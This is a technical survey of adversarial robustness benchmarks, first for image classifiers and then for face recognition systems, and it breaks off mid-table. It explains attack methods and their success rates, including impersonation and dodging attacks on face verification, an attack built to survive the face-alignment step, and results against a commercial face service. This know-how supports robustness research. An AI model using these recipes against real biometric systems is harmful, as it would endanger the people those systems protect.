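# Benchmarking adversarial robustness in face recognition, network architecture and other domains beyond image classification

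## What does a standard robustness benchmark for image classifiers measure?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly despite such changes. A robustness benchmark is a public test of this ability that uses the same images, attacks and limits on the attacker for every model.

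Most adversarial robustness testing began with image classifiers, and researchers have since applied its methods and terms to face recognition, object detection, speech and other tasks. Image classifier benchmarks often use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, permitted changes and knowledge. Dong, Fu and colleagues list the usual options for each in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

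The benchmark limits the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed, and a norm, which is the rule for measuring a change's size. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 (on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1), more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget would let an attacker move one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

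A white-box attacker knows the target model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker knows neither. A black-box attack may query the target and use the scores or labels it returns, or it may be a transfer attack, which builds the adversarial example on a substitute model (a surrogate) and then applies it to the target. Dong and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which classified 92.6% of unaltered images correctly, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A white-box attack of many small steps reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, and the same attack built on a surrogate reduced it to 70.3%. Keeping the weights secret was still poor protection, because three attacks that only queried the model for its scores also reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

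### Three ways of counting

Papers report the outcome of an attack in three main ways that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical test of ten images, the model gets the first one wrong without any attack. For each of the other nine, we know the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools the model, in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
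| Smallest fooling change | already wrong | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Accuracy on the unaltered images, or clean accuracy, is 90%. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can make the model misclassify images 2 to 7, so the model still classifies only the last three correctly. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack, is therefore 30%.

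Attack success rate depends on which images are counted. If a model classifies nine of ten images correctly and an untargeted attack fools it on six of those nine, the rate can be 67% or 70%. Dong and colleagues, for untargeted attacks, count only images that the model first classified correctly, which gives six out of nine. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all the images and treats an image the model misclassified from the start as a success needing no change, which gives seven out of ten.

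The table lists each image's minimum perturbation. Papers usually report the median, which here is 6/255 over the nine images classified correctly before any perturbation. The full row is more informative than the median because it gives robust accuracy at every budget, for example 60% at 4/255, 30% at 8/255 and 10% at 12/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve.

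In practice nobody has that row. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and NP-hard for ℓp budgets even with single-layer networks. An attack finds a change that works, but seldom the smallest one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Suppose a weak attack needs twice the necessary change on every image. At 8/255 it fools only images 2, 3 and 4, and the model scores 60% instead of 30%, though it is no safer.

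### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly at predicting the correct label. Most white-box attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the image's pixels to raise the loss. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. It looks at the sign of the gradient for each value and moves that value by the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, comes to

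xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

where xₖ is the image after k steps, y the correct label, L the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels and η the step size. P is the projection: it pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget, or outside the valid pixel range, back to the nearest permitted one.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the step is 2. A pixel value that started at 120 is now 127, and its gradient is positive. The step raises it to 129, past the limit of 128, so the projection returns it to 128. A neighbouring value started at 60, is now 57 and has a gradient of −0.0004. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so this value still moves by the full 2, to 55. The projection leaves it there because 55 is within the limits of 52 and 68.

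The extra steps can greatly reduce a model's measured accuracy. Dong and colleagues ran FGSM at 8/255 on two defended CIFAR-10 models, one trained on adversarial examples and the other an ensemble of networks trained to disagree. Both kept 56.0% accuracy. Under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random starting point, the adversarially trained model kept 48.3% and the ensemble 12.2%.

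The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model, usually measured in the ℓ2 norm. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, which applies while the correct label is still ahead, and it tries different constants to balance the two terms. The penalty is based on the network's raw class scores, called logits. The attack lowers the penalty by raising the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. If "cat" is correct and scores 5.0, and "dog" is the highest-scoring wrong class at 3.2, the margin is −1.8. The model errs once the margin rises above zero.

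The choice of loss affects other attacks too, including PGD. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defence by dividing all of its logits by a constant. This changed none of the model's decisions, but PGD went from nearly useless to effective. A designer can therefore unintentionally produce a model that looks robust because its logits are large.

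Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a package of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step, halve it when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other targets nine wrong labels in turn, and its loss is a logit difference like Carlini and Wagner's, divided by a spread between the model's top scores so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

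Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The most extreme model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under the package, while its paper had reported 31.4%.

### Adversarial training

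The defence that survived this scrutiny best is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates as training goes along. Standard training picks the weights θ that minimise average loss on unaltered data. Adversarial training puts a second problem inside the first:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

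The inner maximization looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. PGD is usually used to approximate it, since nobody can solve it exactly. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting images. Each training step therefore includes an attack, which is why Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, describes the procedure as computationally demanding and hard to scale up.

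Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones. When the comparison was limited to exactly the same network, the average drop in accuracy on unaltered images was about 8 points for ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The drop was 14 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, but only ten models there had an exact match.

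### RobustBench

RobustBench is an ongoing leaderboard for classifiers of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images. It assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, and limits the change to each image to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm on the two CIFAR sets, 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The standard score is the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. Separate rankings cover natural corruptions such as blur and noise, which involve no attacker.

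Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for every input. These defences tend to make the attack fail without making the model much harder to fool, and no standard test handles them reliably, so the leaderboard does not measure their robustness.

Even with those exclusions, a defence may do well on a fixed test only because it happens to suit that test, so the maintainers also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. RobustBench uses these to complement AutoAttack and ranks each model by its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure any evaluation has produced. A black-box attack beating the white-box ones is a warning sign, since an attacker who knows more should not do worse. Croce and colleagues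 saw this in a 2020 defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each network layer. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered that to 7.40%.

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table on RobustBench included these entries:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
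| Early PGD-based adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Neural ODE defence, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 (rank 2) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Scaling-law model, 2024 (rank 1) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Robustness has improved greatly since 2018, but progress has slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no robust model on the four tracks more recent than 2024. Pixel changes of 8 steps in 255 still lower the top-ranked model's accuracy on tiny photographs by about 20 percentage points, even though it trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images.

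The top two rows differ by one operation, which MeanSparse adds inside the scaling-law model after training. Under AutoAttack, the addition appears to gain about a point and a half. Under an adaptive attack, which replaces the operation's awkward gradient with a usable approximation, the score drops below that of the unmodified model. The same happened with a second base model on the CIFAR-10 table and on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. On current evidence, the operation mainly made the network harder for AutoAttack to attack. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but it ranks second in the best-known column.

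The table is also a poor way to compare network designs, because its entries differ in training data and method as well as in architecture.

### How good is the attack?

A robustness score depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, so Cinà and colleagues benchmarked the attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the model per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest change from any attack that fooled the model. These smallest changes give the best available estimate of the model's true robustness curve, and each attack receives an "optimality" score for how closely its own curve approaches that estimate over the whole range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% would mean that the attack matched the best known result on every image.

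On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best attack, one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. More surprisingly, scores also depended on the software library. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same project, reports that one attack under the ℓ1 norm (which adds up the sizes of all the changes) scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The second library restarted the attack from five random points by default instead of one, and used up its allowance of passes before it could try smaller changes. The gap would presumably shrink with unlimited computing time, but few evaluators have that or check the default number of restarts.

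Using the inventors' own code doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation either. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original implementation of the same attack had a 39.1% success rate and a third-party version had 97%, apparently because the original used cross-entropy and the other used the logit-based loss. An evaluator who used the original would have unknowingly overstated the model's robustness.

No single attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model and so produce the whole robustness curve in one run. Their procedure allocates a fixed number of passes in steps, each time to the attack, restart or target label that most improves the combined result per pass. They chose the mixture on 17 models and tested it on 13 others.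 With 12,000 passes per image, it matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

AutoAttack still does fairly well in the comparison. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, which most published results use, the new ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models and trailed by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack's errors were larger in other settings. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, for example, one ImageNet model scored 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Unlike AutoAttack, the ensemble uses only attacks that follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could still fool it.

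The choice of budget can matter as much as the choice of attack. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings over a range of ℓ2 budgets and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one model classified 66.5% of 1,000 test images correctly, behind two others at 67.8%, but it ranked first when they compared accuracy across the whole range of budgets. The same model was also robust under the ℓ2 norm, with 64.2% accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, but its accuracy was only 9.1% under an ℓ1 budget of 12. Dong and colleagues had reported that adversarial training generalises to threat models it did not train for, which still seems right for the two norms they tested, ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the ℓ1 result shows that it does not hold for every norm.

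### What the classifier setting takes for granted

These benchmarks use different attacks and budgets but share five simplifying assumptions. The model classifies one image at a time. It chooses from a fixed list of labels, all of which appeared in its training data. The label with the highest score is the answer, so nobody has to set a confidence threshold. The attacker's pixels go straight into the network, with no detector, cropping or other preprocessing. The attacker may change any part of the image, but only slightly. Face verification, where a system decides whether two images show the same person, breaks the first three assumptions, and an attacker wearing patterned glasses breaks the last.

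## How does attacking a face recognition system differ from attacking a classifier?

Most face recognition systems have to recognise people who were not in their training data. When a bank enrols a new customer, it stores a numerical description of her face and checks how close later photographs come to it, rather than retraining its network with an extra label for her. An attacker therefore has to push the distance between two images across a threshold instead of aiming for a wrong label. How hard that is depends partly on where the operator set the threshold.

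### From photograph to decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. A detector finds the face in the photograph. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture to bring them to standard positions. The system crops the result and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The network is trained to make embeddings of the same person closer together than those of different people. The system then compares the new embedding with the stored one and declares a match if the two are close enough.

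A face recognition system detects, aligns and resizes the face before passing it to the network. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two-thirds of its errors. *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (2026), which presents an attack on watermarked face photographs, treats these three steps as one function, A, and the network as another, F. The embedding of a photograph x is then F(A(x)), so the attacker alters x but the network receives only A(x).

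Verification compares a photograph with one stored face, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Identification searches many stored faces to find out who someone is, so errors are more likely. If one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers produces a false match, a search through 10,000 strangers produces about ten.

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing face recognition under different kinds of attack, also separates closed-set from open-set systems. A closed-set system only has to recognise people who were in its training data. Identification is then ordinary classification with people as labels, and attacks on classifiers work unchanged. Verification can use labels too, by classifying both photographs and checking that the labels match. An open-set system has to handle people who weren't in the training data, so it compares embeddings, and for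 identification it picks the stored face with the nearest embedding. Phones, banks and border gates need open-set systems, and the rest of this section is about open-set verification.

### Distances in place of class scores

The standard formulas appear in Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of small digital changes to face images. Write f(x) for the embedding of a face image x, scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two images is

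D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

and the system declares a match when D(x₁, x₂) < δ, where δ is the verification threshold.

Many papers use cosine similarity instead, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the two measures carry the same information:

D = 2 − 2 · cosine similarity

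The squared distance therefore runs from 0 to 4, and a low distance corresponds to a high similarity.

An attacker starts with an image x and a reference image r, and looks for an altered image x′ within the perturbation budget ε. In dodging, r shows the same person as x, and the attacker wants the system to miss the match:

maximise D(x′, r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In impersonation, r shows a chosen victim, and the attacker wants a false match:

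minimise D(x′, r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Dodging succeeds once the distance reaches δ, and impersonation once it falls below δ. Some papers call dodging evasion or obfuscation.

The two goals resemble untargeted and targeted attacks on a classifier. But a classifier returns a single label, so an image that receives the victim's label loses its own, whereas a face image can match two people at once. Suppose two strangers' stored embeddings have a squared distance of 1.90, which is a cosine similarity of 0.05 and an angle of about 87 degrees. An embedding halfway between them is about 44 degrees from each, at a squared distance of 0.55. With a threshold of 1.432, the system would match it to both.

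*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) showed that a black-box attack can succeed at impersonation and still fail at dodging, so an impersonator may still be recognisable as himself. The paper proposed an attack that aims for both. A benchmark that tests only impersonation doesn't measure how well the same images would hide someone's identity.

### Rewriting the attacks

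To adapt FGSM and PGD, the attacker replaces the gradient of the classification loss with the gradient of D, then moves the pixels up that gradient to dodge or down it to impersonate. The steps and the projection back into the budget stay the same. Some dodging evaluations use the unaltered photograph as the reference. The distance then starts at zero, where its gradient is also zero, so the attack needs to start with a small random change to the pixels.

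The Carlini-Wagner attack needs more work because its penalty uses logits, which an open-set face model doesn't have. Yang and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the distance still to go before the threshold. For dodging, the attack becomes

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − D(x′, r), 0)

The second term now penalizes an image that still matches, and the constant c plays the same role as before. With a threshold of 1.432 and a starting distance of 0.80, the penalty is 0.632 times c. It falls to 0.132 times c when the distance reaches 1.30, and to zero at 1.432. Beyond that point, more distance doesn't lower the objective, so the optimization only works to shrink the change. Impersonation reverses the penalty to max(D(x′, r) − δ, 0).

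*Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation attack that produces faces with an image generator, uses a similar penalty, max(τ + Δ − s, 0), averaged over several face models. Here s is the cosine similarity to the victim, τ is the threshold and Δ is a small safety margin. The margin makes the attack go slightly past the threshold, which should help when the real target is a different model.

The choice of loss also affects whether an evaluator can reuse the attack images at other thresholds. PGD ignores the threshold and pushes the distance as far as the budget allows, so an evaluator can score one set of PGD images at any threshold. The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the threshold it was given, so its impersonation images would mostly fail at a stricter one, even if the attacker could easily have gone further.

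### Which attack is easier?

ArcFace is a widely used method for training face models. RobFR sets a squared-distance threshold of 1.432 for its ArcFace model, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.284. The table uses two invented pairs of photographs. The genuine pair shows one person twice and has a squared distance of 0.80, while the impostor pair shows two different people and has a squared distance of 1.90. For each attack, the table gives the change in squared distance needed at this threshold and at a stricter one.

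| Threshold | Same threshold as cosine similarity | Dodging, from 0.80 | Impersonation, from 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.432 | 0.284 | up 0.632 | down 0.468 |
| 1.20 | 0.400 | up 0.400 | down 0.700 |

For the same network and photographs, impersonation requires a smaller change in distance than dodging when the threshold is 1.432, but a larger one when it is 1.20. The order flips at a threshold of 1.35, halfway between the two starting distances.

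The distances in the table are between embeddings, but the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. How much a given pixel change alters the distance depends on the network and the photograph, so we can't predict from the table exactly which attack will need the smaller budget. The table does help explain why general statements about the two attacks are unreliable. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder, yet in their white-box tests it needed the smaller median change on 14 of 15 ordinarily trained models. A stricter threshold would have narrowed that gap and might have reversed it.

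### Setting the threshold

A face verification system's false acceptance rate is the share of impostor pairs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine pairs it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is a convenient single number for comparing models, but few operators would choose to run a system at that threshold.

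Suppose a test has 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs. At a threshold of 1.432, the system rejects 20 genuine pairs and accepts 20 impostor pairs. Both error rates are 2%, so the equal error rate is 2% and accuracy is 98%. Lowering the threshold to 1.20 reduces the number of accepted impostor pairs to one, but the system then rejects 80 genuine pairs and accuracy falls to about 96%.

Evaluators on face benchmarks often choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, which here is 1.432. The usual test set is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Its standard protocol uses 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs, split into ten parts with 300 of each kind (*Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). For each part, the evaluator finds the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the other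 nine and applies it to that part (*Mitigating Domain Mismatch in Face Recognition Using Style Matching*, 2021). The result is the average accuracy over all ten. Several later test sets, including AgeDB-30, follow the same procedure (*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, 2026). Yang and colleagues also took their thresholds from LFW's protocol.

The alternative is to fix the false acceptance rate first, for example at 0.1% as Tong and colleagues did, and use whatever threshold produces it. This suits a security claim better, because such a claim is about how often the wrong person gets in. A threshold chosen for best accuracy treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, and a system with high accuracy can still reject many genuine pairs when its false acceptance rate is kept low. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) reports that one commercial system scored 90.35%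 under the standard LFW protocol but accepted only 58.56% of genuine pairs when its false acceptance rate was held to 0.1%.

A best-accuracy threshold need not be lenient, though. When a model separates genuine from impostor pairs well, many thresholds give almost the same accuracy, and which one scores best is close to arbitrary. The thresholds in RobFR range from 1.083 to 1.683 for open models that all exceed 98% accuracy. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) found that a larger ArcFace network reached a false acceptance rate of 0.001 on LFW at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.189, which is looser than the 0.284 RobFR used for its own ArcFace model. This is only weak evidence because the networks differ, but RobFR's impersonation test may have been stricter than one set at a false acceptance rate of 0.001. Readers can't tell, because RobFR doesn't give a false acceptance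 rate for its threshold.

A dodging result needs the false rejection rate as well as the false acceptance rate, because an extremely strict threshold makes dodging trivial when the system already rejects many genuine users. At a threshold of 1.20 in the invented test above, 8% of genuine pairs fail before any attack. RobFR computes its success rate over all pairs, including those the model already gets wrong, so those 8% would count as successful dodges.

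Operators of high-security systems use false acceptance rates far below 0.001. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports face verification results at a rate of one in a million, and Amazon advises police users of its Rekognition service to require a confidence score of at least 99 out of 100. Kim and colleagues reran an earlier impersonation attack on Rekognition at three settings. It succeeded on 21.1% of LFW targets at the default score of 80, on 9.3% at 90 and on 0.3% at 99. The team's own improved attack succeeded on 92.8% at 99. Testing only the weaker attack at this strict threshold would have made the system look safe, much as a weak attack can make a classifier look robust.

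### How many impostor pairs does it take?

At a false acceptance rate of 0.001, a system wrongly accepts three of LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs. Three errors in 3,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.0029, at 95% confidence. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, an evaluator needs roughly 100 false acceptances, which means 100,000 independent impostor pairs for a rate of 0.001 and 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Showing only that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent pairs with no false acceptances.

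Other protocols form many more pairs. BLUFR, which uses all of LFW's photographs, has about 47 million impostor scores in each of its ten trials, according to *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014). *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) uses 4 billion.

But these counts overstate the evidence because the same photograph appears in many pairs. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, set thresholds with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs, and point out that their sample size is still 500. One unusual face affects 499 pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated a test of 50 people with five images each, in which two algorithms had the same true rate of false acceptances. Three of the six confidence interval methods they tried could have led an evaluator to conclude that one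 algorithm was worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, adjusted for the shared images, because it also remains reliable when error rates are close to zero.

Very low rates remain hard to estimate even with millions of pairs. Kim and colleagues needed thresholds for one in a million and had too few pairs in LFW, so they repeatedly drew 4,096 people from a larger collection, with one photograph each. Each draw gives about 8.4 million pairs, of which the eight most similar decide the threshold. For their ArcFace network, the results were:

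| False acceptance rate | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.198 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.253 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.542 |

Each tenfold step raises the threshold by 0.05 to 0.06, except the last, which raises it by 0.23. A few mislabelled photographs could cause this jump, because two pictures of one person under different names would count as a very similar impostor pair. The last threshold also rejects far more genuine pairs. On CFP-FP, a test set that pairs frontal with profile views, the network accepted 97.3% of genuine pairs at the one in 100,000 threshold and 53.6% at the one in a million threshold. If label errors did inflate the last threshold, the correct value is lower, and impersonation at that rate is easier than the published results suggest.

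### The attack has to survive the crop

Yang and colleagues detected, aligned and cropped each face before attacking it, so the altered pixels went directly to the face model. Someone who uploads an altered photograph can't control exactly which pixels reach the model, because the system will align and resample the photograph first.

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the difference for privacy tools, which use dodging to help people keep their online photographs out of face searches. They examined thirteen published methods and found that none published after 2021 aligned the face when measuring protection, as far as they could tell from the evaluations. Many shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size instead. The team then attacked photographs using PGD with momentum, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They found that 54.8% of the altered images dodged recognition when the whole photograph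 was shrunk, compared with 24.4% when the same files went through detection, alignment and cropping.

In a breakdown on 300 photographs, resampling accounted for 26.6 points of a 30.9-point loss, while the crop, which cuts away part of the perturbation, accounted for only 4.7. Shrinking a photograph samples it at a grid of positions, and the attack had fitted its fine pixel pattern to one grid. Moving the grid by half an output pixel, with nothing else changed, lowered the attack's success against one network from 66.0% to 10.5%.

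The attacker can fix this by including the alignment step in the optimisation, so that gradients flow back through the crop to the original photograph. With that change, success through the full pipeline rose from 24.4% to 74.6%. An evaluator who tests only the first attack would overestimate the recognition system's robustness, because that attack doesn't account for resampling.

The crop also changes the false acceptance rate at a given threshold. Most of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one per network, which date from 2021 and are supposed to give a rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that these thresholds accept 0.8% to 2.0% of impostor pairs on aligned crops, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. A threshold that is too lenient makes impersonation look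 easier than it is and dodging look harder. When the team reran two published impersonation methods and corrected only the threshold, the methods' success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

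## How robust are face recognition models to small digital changes?

Ordinary face recognition models have almost no robustness against an attacker who knows their weights. The main evidence is still RobFR, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in 2020 and revised in 2021. For each of its fifteen ordinarily trained models, changing pixel values by at most one or two steps out of 255 reversed the decision on half of the image pairs. Adversarial training raised this threshold to about ten steps, but the resulting models misjudged roughly one in ten unaltered pairs. These figures look sound, but some of the conclusions that Yang and colleagues drew from them are weaker, and at least one is inconsistent with their own tables.

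### What RobFR tested

Four of the fifteen models are public: FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Yang and colleagues trained the other eleven to compare designs. Six of these use the same loss function but different networks, five of which are lightweight, with 1 to 4 million weights. The remaining five use the same large network, IResNet50, which has 44 million weights, but different loss functions.

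Most face losses treat each person in the training data as a label. The plain softmax loss, which ordinary classifiers also use, rewards the network for giving the right person the highest score. The losses behind CosFace and ArcFace require the right person's score to exceed the others by a margin, which packs each person's embeddings more tightly together. FaceNet instead uses a triplet loss, which compares three photographs at a time. It pulls the embeddings of two photographs of the same person together and pushes the embedding of a different person's photograph away.

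The benchmark also covers nine defended models and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. Its image pairs come from LFW, CFP-FP, YouTube Faces (a set of video clips) and MegaFace (6,000 random pairs). The detailed figures are all for LFW, but Yang and colleagues report similar overall conclusions on the other three datasets.

The benchmark measured attack success at a fixed budget and over a range of budgets, and also searched for the minimum perturbation that fooled the model on each pair of face images. The success rate includes pairs that the model got wrong before any attack. This hardly matters for the undefended models, which misjudge less than 2% of LFW pairs, but the least accurate defended model misjudges 15%. All of these errors count as successful attacks at a budget of zero and as minimum perturbations of zero, which slightly lowers the model's median minimum perturbation.

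### Ten steps instead of two

Under the basic iterative method with 20 steps, the median ℓ∞ change in pixel values needed for dodging ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 across the fifteen undefended models. For impersonation, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.41. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so the smallest possible change in a saved photograph is 1. An attacker could use a change of 0.77 only by feeding numbers directly to the network.

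To adapt adversarial training to faces, Yang and colleagues trained a network to identify the people in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and used PGD to alter each photograph to raise the classification loss. PGD took nine steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. The resulting robustness carried over to the usual evaluation, which compares embeddings, even though the attack was different. The test attack changes the distance between photographs of people who were not in the training data.

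The table compares the two kinds of training for each loss. The changes are medians in pixel values, under the same attack as above.

| Loss | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | Dodging, standard | Dodging, adversarial | Impersonation, standard | Impersonation, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% | 91.3% | 1.66 | 10.34 | 1.41 | 10.23 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 88.9% | 1.50 | 9.88 | 1.25 | 12.69 |
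| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 85.0% | 1.41 | 9.88 | 0.92 | 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 86.2% | 1.78 | 9.83 | 1.09 | 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 87.7% | 1.72 | 9.89 | 1.25 | 11.42 |

An accuracy of 91.3% on LFW, where guessing would score 50%, means about 520 errors in 6,000 pairs, compared with about 24 for the standard model. The margin losses did worse here than plain softmax. They reduced accuracy more and made dodging no harder, although three of the four did make impersonation harder.

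Some of the lost accuracy may come from a difference in training data rather than from adversarial training. Yang and colleagues name the training data only for the defended models, so the standard models may have been trained on a larger dataset.

Adversarial training also helps less under the ℓ2 norm, which RobFR rescales to a typical change per pixel value. For the softmax model, it raised the median change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for dodging from 0.78 to 2.06, a factor of 2.6. The factor was about 6 under ℓ∞, the norm used in training.

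A stronger attack might fool the models with smaller changes. This matters little for the undefended models, for which the changes found are already close to the minimum possible. It could matter for the defended models, which this study did not test using restarts or a package like AutoAttack.

### What the accuracy figure hides

RobFR measured accuracy only at the thresholds that gave the best accuracy. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) retested four of the benchmark's adversarially trained models and also set the threshold by false acceptance rate. TRADES, in the table, is a variant of adversarial training with a separate term for consistency between the altered and unaltered image, which lets the designer trade accuracy against robustness.

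| Training and loss | Strangers accepted at best-accuracy threshold | Genuine pairs accepted at best-accuracy threshold | Genuine pairs accepted when 0.1% of strangers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 7.2% | 84.2% | 38.9% |
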